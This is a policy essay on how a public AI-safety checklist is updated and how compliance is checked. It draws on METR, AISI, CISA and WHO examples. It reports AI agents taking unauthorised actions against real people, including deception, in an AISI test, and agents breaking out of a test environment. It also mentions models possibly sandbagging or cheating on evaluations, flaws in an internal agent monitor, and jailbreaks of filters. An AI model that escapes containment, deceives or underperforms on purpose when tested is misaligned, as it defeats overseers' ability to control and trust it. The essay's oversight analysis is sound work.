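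Secrecy is a limited defence. FAR.AI found that some successful jailbreaks used ingredients that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes, so leaving those out of a register would mostly keep them from small developers. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, because fewer people can check the evidence. A sensible compromise is to publish where a method fails but restrict the details of how to make it fail. For example, a firm with Polish-speaking customers needs to know if a filter works badly in Polish, and it can act on that without seeing the attacks.

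## Keeping the list up to date

The evidence for filtering training data went from encouraging to doubtful in about 15 months. A public body that maintains a checklist therefore has to decide how often to review each item and what should prompt an earlier review. Both decisions depend on how fast AI is changing.

### How fast a list ages

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so over *t* months it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/3.6.

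An older METR estimate, from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gives slower growth, with a doubling time of about 196 days (6.5 months) for models from 2019 onward.

| Time between reviews | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 24 months | 100-fold | 13-fold |

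Task length is not a measure of risk. A chatbot can leak a patient's appointment in seconds, and a model that can do a month of bookkeeping is no more likely to leak it than one that can do an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, in terms of the time a person would need, not how long a model can work alone.

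The trend may not hold either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the jump from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. METR and Naam could both be right, because METR's test tasks are less messy than the everyday work Naam considers.

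The calculation is still useful for setting review dates because it shows how outdated an item's assumptions could become between reviews. The item "Write down which uses the product rules out" depends on almost no assumptions about what models can do, so a yearly review is enough. An item that lets agents use the open internet during testing depends on an assumption about what they will do there, which could fail within months.

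Tests also become outdated. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult cyber range yet, a simulated network for testing whether a model can hack, in its first round. A checklist item that used that range to tell stronger models from weaker ones would have needed a new test almost immediately. Safeguards have the same problem. Bengio (2025) wrote, in introducing an update to the International AI Safety Report, that their effectiveness varies over time and between applications.

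### How other fields keep their lists current

A traditional medical guideline is a long document that a committee rewrites every few years. The editors of a *living* guideline keep searching for new studies and revise individual recommendations when the evidence justifies it. The World Health Organization used this method for Covid-19 drugs. A British trial showed that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among severely ill patients, and its preliminary report prompted a WHO review on 22 June 2020. The WHO published its recommendation on 2 September, 72 days later.

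The WHO took longer to withdraw a treatment. In September 2021 it recommended a pair of laboratory-made antibodies for some patients. Two months later the omicron variant appeared, and the antibodies worked poorly against it. The WHO first narrowed its advice, then advised strongly against the antibodies in September 2022, about ten months after omicron appeared. The treatment failed because the virus changed, much as a filter fails when attackers find a new way around it. An AI checklist should also be revised one item at a time, but even a standing panel of experts can be slow to reverse its advice.

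The closest thing to a mitigation register is probably the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA began in 2021. Each entry names a software flaw that attackers are already using and a date by which federal civilian agencies must fix it. CISA adds a flaw only when there is a clear remedy, a good rule for any list of required actions. On 5 December 2026 the catalogue had 1,814 entries with due dates, and 75 of those dates had fallen in the previous 60 days, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*.

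The directive that makes the catalogue binding changes much less often. The 2021 version usually gave agencies two weeks to fix a new flaw. Its replacement, issued in June 2026, sorts flaws by whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to fix the worst cases, according to Smith (2026) in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. In exchange, CISA (2026) lets them put off fixing lower-risk flaws. One of the agency's reasons for the change was that AI increases the number of flaws people find and shortens the time available to fix them, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains.

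Federal agencies have faced deadlines this short. On a Tuesday in October 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

But publishing a deadline doesn't ensure that organisations fix the software. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations, most of them presumably outside the federal government and so not bound by CISA's deadlines. CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Adding entries faster would not have helped organisations that were already behind.

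The European Union updates its reference documents on industrial pollution far more slowly. The European Commission aims to revise each document within eight years. For each industry, it brings together companies, national governments and environmental groups to agree on the "best available techniques" for limiting emissions, using measurements from working plants. National governments vote on the conclusions, and regulators then have four years to update existing plants' permits to match.

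It often takes longer. The Commission adopted the document for large combustion plants, including power plants, in 2006 and its replacement in 2017, and existing plants had until August 2021 to comply. In January 2021 an EU court annulled the new conclusions because the Commission had used the wrong voting rules, but left them in force while the Commission adopted them again. Fifteen years is a defensible pace for equipment that costs hundreds of millions of euros and lasts for decades, but it would be useless for a chatbot filter. The evidence is the part worth copying, because the experts compare what real plants emit. No current AI mitigation has comparable records.

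### How often the AI rules change

The review provisions in current AI rules mostly run on cycles of a year or more.

| List | What gets revised | Planned interval | Delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO Covid-19 guideline | One recommendation | Whenever the evidence justifies it | 72 days for the first; about 10 months for a full reversal |
| US vulnerability catalogue | One entry | Continuous | Median of 43 days before organisations fix a flaw |
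| EU pollution documents | The document for a whole industry | 8 years | 11 years between editions for large combustion plants, then 4 to comply |
| California's SB 53 | Each company's framework; the law's definitions | Yearly | State's first recommendations on definitions due by 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Each company's framework; reports on its most capable models; the Code | 12 months; 6 months; 2 years | First review of the Code due by mid-2027 |
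| EU harmonised AI standards | One standard | 5 years | Standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025; one standard published by October 2026 |

In California, a large frontier developer reviews its own framework every year, and a state department recommends changes to definitions such as "frontier developer", which only the legislature can change. Neither process includes a state check of whether a particular mitigation still works. None of the three sets of AI rules requires a public body to keep a current list of mitigations.

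Companies can do more than the minimum. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code, adds tests triggered by specific events to the scheduled reviews. The template's fictional developer runs light tests whenever effective computing power doubles, before it gives the model new tools, and before new teams get access. It fully reassesses its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip that reassessment if the model hasn't changed since its last report, is similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one, or will be followed onto the market by a more capable model within a month. The last exception avoids wasted work, but it needs a limit, since a developer that keeps delaying the new release by a few weeks could postpone the reassessment indefinitely.

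*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes a dilemma in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait leave people exposed. The first risk is a reason to revise the list slowly. A good update procedure reduces both risks, because an early mistake does less harm if someone can correct it quickly.

### A procedure for changing the list

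The procedure below borrows from all of these examples. The times are judgements, and no public body has tried the whole sequence.

| Step | Who holds the power | Routine change | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The public body's editors | Every 3 to 12 months | Not applicable |
| Review trigger | Anyone may report one; the editors must answer | Answer within 14 days | Answer the same day |
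| Proposal | Anyone with evidence | Within a month of the review opening | Editors write it at once |
| Evidence check | Independent technical panel | 4 to 8 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Consultation | Editors run it; anyone may comment | 30 days | After the decision |
| Decision | Head of the public body for methods; minister or legislature for objectives | 2 weeks for methods; longer for objectives | Head of the public body may suspend a method for 90 days |
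| Version number | Editors | On publication | On publication |
| Transition period | Whoever made the decision | 90 days | 3 days |
| Retirement | Whoever could have added the item | At a scheduled review | Not applicable |

Each register entry already has its own expiry date, so the editors can review entries one at a time. Methods that rely on frontier models lacking certain abilities need a check every three months, because the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 1.8-fold in that time if METR's recent trend continued. A yearly check is enough for most items aimed at small developers.

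**Review triggers.** A trigger should oblige the editors to open a review, without deciding the outcome in advance. Five events would cover most cases:

- a serious incident or near miss that the item should have prevented;
- an independent test in which someone defeats an accepted method cheaply;
- a model that passes a test which the item treats as hard;
- a new kind of access for models, such as permission to spend money;
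- a change to a law or standard on which the item relies.

The editors need discretion over vague reports, or they will have more complaints than they can handle. The first two events should always trigger a review, because admitting that an accepted method has failed is embarrassing and editors with a choice might avoid it. When the editors decline to open a review, they should publish their reasons so that outside researchers can challenge those reasons.

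Anyone should be able to propose a change to the checklist if they cite a real case of harm, as Deon requires, or a test result. Letting only the public body propose changes would keep the number of proposals down, but it would also exclude the people who find the failures. Each proposal should contain the exact new wording, because people can agree to "strengthen the testing item" and later discover that they meant different things.

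The people who check the evidence should have no financial stake in the result, which is difficult because AI companies employ so many of the experts. Panel members could declare their interests and stand aside when the panel reviews a former employer's method. Emergency decisions will often have to come before a full test. METR says that running its time-horizon tests on one model usually takes at least one to two weeks.

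A 30-day consultation gives companies time to point out unworkable wording. Unlike large companies, small ones rarely reply, so the editors should also phone a handful of them and ask them to try the new item. After an emergency change, the editors can consult while the temporary version is in force.

The head of the public body can approve a change of method on the panel's advice, but elected officials should decide any change of objective. Companies should supply evidence at every stage but never have a vote. The emergency power needs to expire automatically, and a 90-day limit would allow roughly enough time to complete the routine steps.

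**Version number.** Developers mainly want to know whether a revision requires them to do anything. The first part of the version number could change only when it does. Moving from 4.2 to 4.3 might add another accepted method, while moving to 5.0 would bring new work. Old versions must remain public because inspectors have to judge a product by the list in force when it was released. Developers with a safety case also need the version number. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) envisage safety cases as versioned documents that change with every round of testing.

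**Transition period.** A newly accepted method can take effect at once because nobody has to use it, but developers need time to prepare for a new duty. How much time they get should depend on the danger of waiting as well as the work involved. CISA gave agencies 180 days to prepare for its new deadlines. If METR's recent trend holds, the length of tasks AI models can complete would triple in that time. A developer who can't meet a three-day emergency deadline should have to switch off the affected feature until the fix is ready.

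Editors can retire an item when the harm has disappeared, when suppliers prevent it by default, or when good evidence shows that the step doesn't help. An item may still be needed after its test stops being useful, so editors must judge the two separately. Once models beat the hardest hacking test, for example, the test no longer ranks them, but the need for an item on hacking has grown. Requiring editors to renew each item every two years would stop outdated items from accumulating, but a useful item could lapse because nobody renewed it. A safer rule is to require a decision by that date and keep the item in force until the editors make one.

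### What one incident changed

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to revise its rules quickly in 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run 122 times across seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including attempts at deception. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

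AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment that same month. In effect, AISI's staff had followed an out-of-date checklist item. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

The response came in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
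|---|---|
| 25–28 July | The agents took the unauthorised actions |
| 28 July | Monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff contained the incident within about an hour |
| 4 August | AISI published its account, having paused its riskiest hacking tests, and promised three changes |
| 1 October | AISI reported that it had made the changes and could resume most testing |

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes as the first phase of the work: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a reassessment of how AISI designs its tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

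It took an hour to stop the tests but 65 days to replace the rule. A public body would probably be no faster, so the procedure lets the body's head suspend a method before a better one is ready. If a checklist can only be changed by full revision, people will either leave a dangerous method in place for two months or rush out a bad replacement.

The investigation also shows why editors shouldn't skip the evidence check. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. An editor who skipped the check might have added only an item on checking instructions, which would have left much of the problem in place.

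A trigger based on capability might have prevented the incident. AISI could have added a note to the permission for open internet access, requiring a new decision whenever a model scored well above the ones for which it had first approved that access. AISI already measures such scores as part of its work, so this trigger would have required very little extra work. AISI could still have made the wrong decision, since it says it did not anticipate behaviour of this severity. Its October account shows that the new controls exist, but finding out how well they work will take many more tests.

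### Which version the law should cite

A voluntary list is fairly simple to revise, but a law that requires developers to follow the list has to specify which version applies.

Suppose a state requires makers of hiring software to follow version 3 of a national checklist. The requirement is clear, and only the legislature can change it. But the state will still be enforcing version 3 when the public body that publishes the checklist has reached version 7. US federal regulations generally have this limitation, because an agency that cites an outside standard adopts only the edition it names. In 2012, the workplace safety regulator OSHA updated its hard-hat rule to accept the 1997, 2003 and 2009 editions of an industry standard. When the industry published another edition in 2014, OSHA could not add it without changing the rule again.

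The state could instead require developers to follow the latest version of the checklist. The law would then stay current, but whoever edits the checklist could create a legal duty for thousands of firms by adding a line. Courts in several American states have struck down laws that adopted another body's future rules, on the grounds that legislators can't give away their power to make law.

CISA's catalogue shows that citing the latest version of a list can work, since agencies must fix whatever is on it today. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that CISA also plans to update the directive's guidance on a rolling basis. But CISA writes both the directive and the catalogue, Congress gave it the power to issue such directives, and the directives bind only other federal agencies. A list that binds private companies needs stronger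 checks on the people who edit it.

One protection is to fix the objectives in law and let a regulator update the methods. For example, the legislature could decide that no patient may see another's appointments, and the regulator could decide which precautions count. But a change in methods can amount to a new duty. If the regulator removes the only cheap way to meet an objective from the register, a firm could have to pay much more even though the law's wording has not changed. Changes above a stated cost should therefore go through the slower procedure for changing objectives.

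Another option is to treat the latest version as evidence of good conduct rather than as law. Britain's Highway Code works this way for many of its rules. Breaking such a rule is not an offence in itself, but a court can take it into account when deciding who was at fault in a crash. A developer who followed the current checklist could likewise be presumed to have taken reasonable care, and one who used a different method could try to prove that it was as good. This suits a two-person firm, which gets certainty but remains free to use another method. The presumption has to lapse when the editors withdraw a method, or it will protect developers who keep using one known to have failed. It also has little effect where developers face neither lawsuits nor regulatory scrutiny.

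Legislators can also keep a veto. A British minister must put any substantive change to the Highway Code before Parliament, and either House can block it within 40 days. A 40-day wait is acceptable for a new objective but too slow for an emergency. The veto also relies on legislators noticing that a technical change matters.

Each edition of a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption of compliance only after the European Commission approves it by publishing a reference to it in the EU's official journal. This prevents the standards bodies from changing the law by themselves, but it further delays a process that was already late.

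The best arrangement for AI is probably a law that fixes the objectives, gives legislators a veto over changes to them, and presumes that anyone who follows the latest register complies. Emergency suspensions would take effect immediately and expire unless the public body confirmed them. A country with a strict constitutional rule against delegation might need a regulator to formally adopt each version of the register, which would slow updates.

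### What frequent changes cost

People lose track of changes to the rules. On 5 December 2026, nearly six months after CISA replaced its 2021 directive, the 0dayNews page still attributed the catalogue's deadlines to the old directive. If a site devoted to software flaws can miss that change, a two-person firm with a clinic's booking page is unlikely to notice what changed between versions 4.2 and 5.0 of the checklist. The public body could send every registered user a one-page notice listing only what they must now do differently.

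Each revision also creates work for people who had no part in it. Six days after CISA issued its directive, FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, announced that it would make its own new rules mandatory by 7 December 2026 to match. Revising a checklist that other laws, contracts and insurance policies cite would set off similar changes every time.

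Frequent revisions would burden small firms. The model list for downstream developers would take two people about a week before launch, or ten working days between them. If each of them then spent a day on every quarterly revision, that would add eight working days a year. Routine changes for small developers should therefore come once a year on a fixed date, and emergency changes should be limited to methods that have failed. Their list will sometimes lack the best available method as a result.

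Lobbying may be the hardest problem to control. A company that fails to weaken an item in March can try again in June, and it may have a full-time employee to do this. The two-person firm and the patients won't attend either meeting. The editors also depend on the largest companies for much of their evidence, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

A public body could refuse to reopen a settled item for a year unless someone brings new evidence. It could also publish who asked for each change and who paid for the research behind it. Neither rule would catch a long series of small concessions that each sound reasonable, so once a year somebody outside the editorial team should compare the current list with the one from two years earlier and ask whether the public would have accepted all the changes at once.

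## Checking that the list was followed

A developer can download the newest version of a checklist and tick every box without doing any of the work, as some surgical teams in Ontario did. A public body has four ways to check whether the work was done. It can accept the developer's attestation, inspect documents, send in an outside auditor, or have an examiner test the product.

### One item, checked four ways

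Suppose a checklist item covers the clinic's booking chatbot. The item requires the developer to make 300 varied attempts to get the chatbot to reveal another patient's appointment, and to keep the transcripts. The developer may release the chatbot only if every attempt fails.

In an **attestation**, one of the founders signs a statement that the firm ran the tests and passed. This takes minutes and may remind a founder who had forgotten the item, but it won't stop a founder from lying or catch an honest mistake. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An employee who attested during those months that the filters were working could have done so in good faith.

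Attestation is more useful as a supplement to other checks. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist". The answers made the testers more confident that their measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Outside testers often have to ask the company things like whether it trained the model on material resembling the test.

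In a document inspection, the firm sends its transcripts and version record to an inspector, who can see whether it tested the version it released and whether the 300 attempts are just five attempts reworded. The inspector can also compare some transcripts with the server's logs. If the firm invented 30 of the 300 transcripts, checking 30 at random against the logs would expose at least one fake about 96% of the time. But the inspector sees only what the firm sends, and the firm might leave out an earlier round of tests in which the chatbot leaked.

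A careful reader can also find bad reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

**Outside audit.** An auditor chooses which evidence to look at. They can ask for every test run, including abandoned ones, and question the programmer without the founder in the room. That would probably uncover the earlier leak. It would not show that a 301st attempt would have succeeded if it was of a kind nobody at the firm had thought of. Audits also take a lot of time. The manual audit of one chatbot in Paul and Nandy's trial took 72 hours, nearly as long as the whole model list would take a two-person firm.

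**The examiner runs its own tests** by attacking a working copy of the chatbot loaded with invented patient records. These tests can find leaks that the firm's tests missed, but they can't show whether the firm did any testing, because a careless firm may have built a sound product by luck.

Products can also behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model might do something similar without being programmed to, so METR had another AI review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating.

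Examiners need to return after a company has fixed the problems they found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

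| Level | Access needed | Catches | Misses | Rough time for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | None | A forgotten item | Lies and honest mistakes | Minutes |
| Documents | Transcripts and version record | Missing, repetitive or invented tests | Failures that the firm left out | 1 day |
| Outside audit | Full logs and staff | Hidden failures | Attacks that nobody tried | 9 days |
| Examiner's tests | A working copy with invented patients | Leaks that the firm's tests missed | Skipped tests and later changes | 3 days |

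The audit figure comes from Paul and Nandy's trial, and the other times are guesses.

No public body could audit thousands of small firms, so most would only sign a statement that they had followed the list. Suppose skipping the tests saves a firm $5,000 and the public body inspects 2% of firms a year. The fine would have to exceed $250,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average, and a fine that size would close a two-person firm. If the public body instead asked 20% of firms for their transcripts, the fine would only have to exceed $25,000. Quick checks on many firms therefore suit small developers better than thorough checks on a few. Examiners could visit every frontier developer because there are so few.

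### How the largest companies score

Independent raters already judge frontier developers, mostly from public documents. The newest broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026.

Two earlier ratings addressed narrower questions. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, compared 12 companies' safety frameworks with established risk management. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept promises they made in 2023 and 2024.

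| Rater | What they judged | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Safety practices | 37 indicators, graded by seven reviewers | Highest grade C+ |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | The text of safety frameworks | 65 criteria | 8% to 35% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Promises kept | A rubric based on eight commitments | Average just over 50%; highest 83% |

Only the last one measures whether companies kept their word. A framework that scores 35% falls far short of good risk management on paper, but the company may have followed all of it.

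The raters also disagree about which company is best. Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI first, while Anthropic had the highest grade in the 2026 index. Both results could be right, since the raters looked at different years and questions, and the index's reviewers chose their own weights.

Missing disclosures also distort the scores. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 companies zero for protecting model weights. A company that guards its weights closely but publishes nothing about it would get the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. A regulator who used such scores as evidence of compliance would partly be measuring how much each company publishes.

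### What a framework requires and what it permits

A company can also keep every promise in its safety framework because it promised very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how strongly each passage of OpenAI's April 2025 framework pushes someone towards an action. On the paper's scale, a passage can allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and only a demand makes the action mandatory.

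Coggins and colleagues compared the framework with 24 categories of AI risk from a research catalogue. They found no demand to evaluate anything, only requests for some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three. In the other 18, which include leaks of private information and unfair discrimination, the framework allows evaluation but doesn't request it.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, can reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group or decide without consulting it. A board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI also removed the levels "low" and "medium" from the framework, saying it had not used them in its operations. Coggins and colleagues interpret this as encouraging the release of models with a medium capability for severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds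 of billions of dollars in damage.

Some of this is less damning than it sounds. One reason they give for finding no demands is that the framework is only a PDF file, but that is true of every voluntary policy. Dropping an unused label is also weak encouragement. They also write that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, but OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the chief executive had left it and that Zico Kolter, an outside professor, would chair it. The power to overrule the safety group is the more serious finding, because the framework's text plainly grants it.

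These findings apply to the April 2025 text. OpenAI has since described further safeguards for training and internal use. More importantly, since January 2026 California has required the biggest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI can now be legally required to run the evaluations its framework calls for. The chief executive could still overrule the safety group without breaking the framework, because the framework allows it.

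Anyone drafting a checklist item can apply the same test by asking whether a developer could do the opposite and still comply.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best recent test of outside access concerns the hard question of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Any speedup matters for safety because it leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives.

Anthropic's own framework has a threshold for AI speeding up research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

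In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reported the company's statement that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two times.

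For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read the private version of the report and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

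An inspector with only the public report would have found nothing wrong, since 1.97 is less than two.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff did about 28 person-weeks of work at Anthropic. Besides reading reports, they held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

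METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

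Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and then continued at the old pace. That argument is much harder to make with access to the unreleased models as well.

The interviews and staff polls needed checking too. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a programmer who finishes an experiment's code in an hour may still wait days for the experiment to run. METR gave the polls little weight and estimated that the company's progress was about two times faster.

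### Where the access stopped

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concludes from the public text that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, but notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up were redacted.

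Anthropic could also refuse requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed all this, and acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

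On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The company had already said in an earlier filing that it might meet the threshold imminently, so the timing alone does not show that METR prompted the statement.

The British Parliament's business committee then asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a reason to withhold material from publication is not a reason to withhold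 it from a committee doing essential scrutiny. Byrne is right about the principle, but Anthropic could still worry that each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and a parliamentary committee is less used to guarding trade secrets than a regulator is.

Before METR published, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check. Gyges wrote that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that its employees' social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR contradicted Anthropic over the threshold, which counts against the charge that it is too friendly to disagree. The dropped check and the redactions support the charge about authority.

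Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among the things an evaluator needs. METR took no fee, but it still relies on Anthropic for permission to come back.

The formal terms of a review don't predict how much the public gets to see. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a lighter review in October, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that it made no redactions. The reviewers had worked only from the company's own risk report. Earlier in 2026, four companies took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from their internal agents, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The heavy redactions came when METR examined the information that competitors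 would most want.

A checklist item on outside assessment should therefore settle the terms before the assessors arrive. The terms could let assessors send their full report to a regulator who must keep it secret, and bar the company from cancelling an assessment once it has begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face argues that repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team could repeat METR's analysis, the public would have less need to trust METR.

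### What governments can demand

The European Commission doesn't need a company's invitation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can:

- demand documents and information from the model's provider;
- evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- ask the provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model;
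- fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Officials must protect the trade secrets they see, so companies have less excuse to withhold them. These powers cover all four levels of checking. It is less clear how far they apply to a model that a company uses internally and never puts on the market, the kind that mattered most in METR's assessment.

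American states have less power to check compliance themselves. SB 53 gives California no express right to test a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. From January 2027, New York's law will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

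SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An attorney general who thought "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading would have to overcome that defence. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, which at least preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

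### The case for "trust but verify"

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends California's general approach. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose their evidence. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. If the approach works, officials also learn something from each disclosure that they can use to write better rules.

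Singer and colleagues want California to build on SB 53 by strengthening its capacity for evaluation, making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research.

California has made much more progress on trust than on verification. A state that can punish a false statement but has no way to find one will depend on whistleblowers and private evaluators such as METR, and Gyges's objection about revocable authority then applies to the whole system. Tests go out of date within months, which is a good reason to let examiners change them. A company could argue that this also makes compulsory verification premature, but it is a poor reason to keep examiners out.

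People who understand these systems also tend to move between the companies and the bodies that check them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that a state will struggle to hire examiners with no ties to the industry, though they don't make the report's argument wrong.

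### Certificates for small developers

A two-person firm needs something lighter, and Gao and colleagues suggested tiered certificates. Two existing schemes show what a certificate can cover.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, covers who in an organisation is responsible, how the organisation assesses risks, and how it reviews its own work. Certifiers usually audit an organisation every three years and make shorter visits in between. UL 3115, from the American safety-testing company UL Solutions, covers products that contain AI. It is closer to what the clinic wants to know, because a firm can have an orderly management system and still have a chatbot that leaks data.

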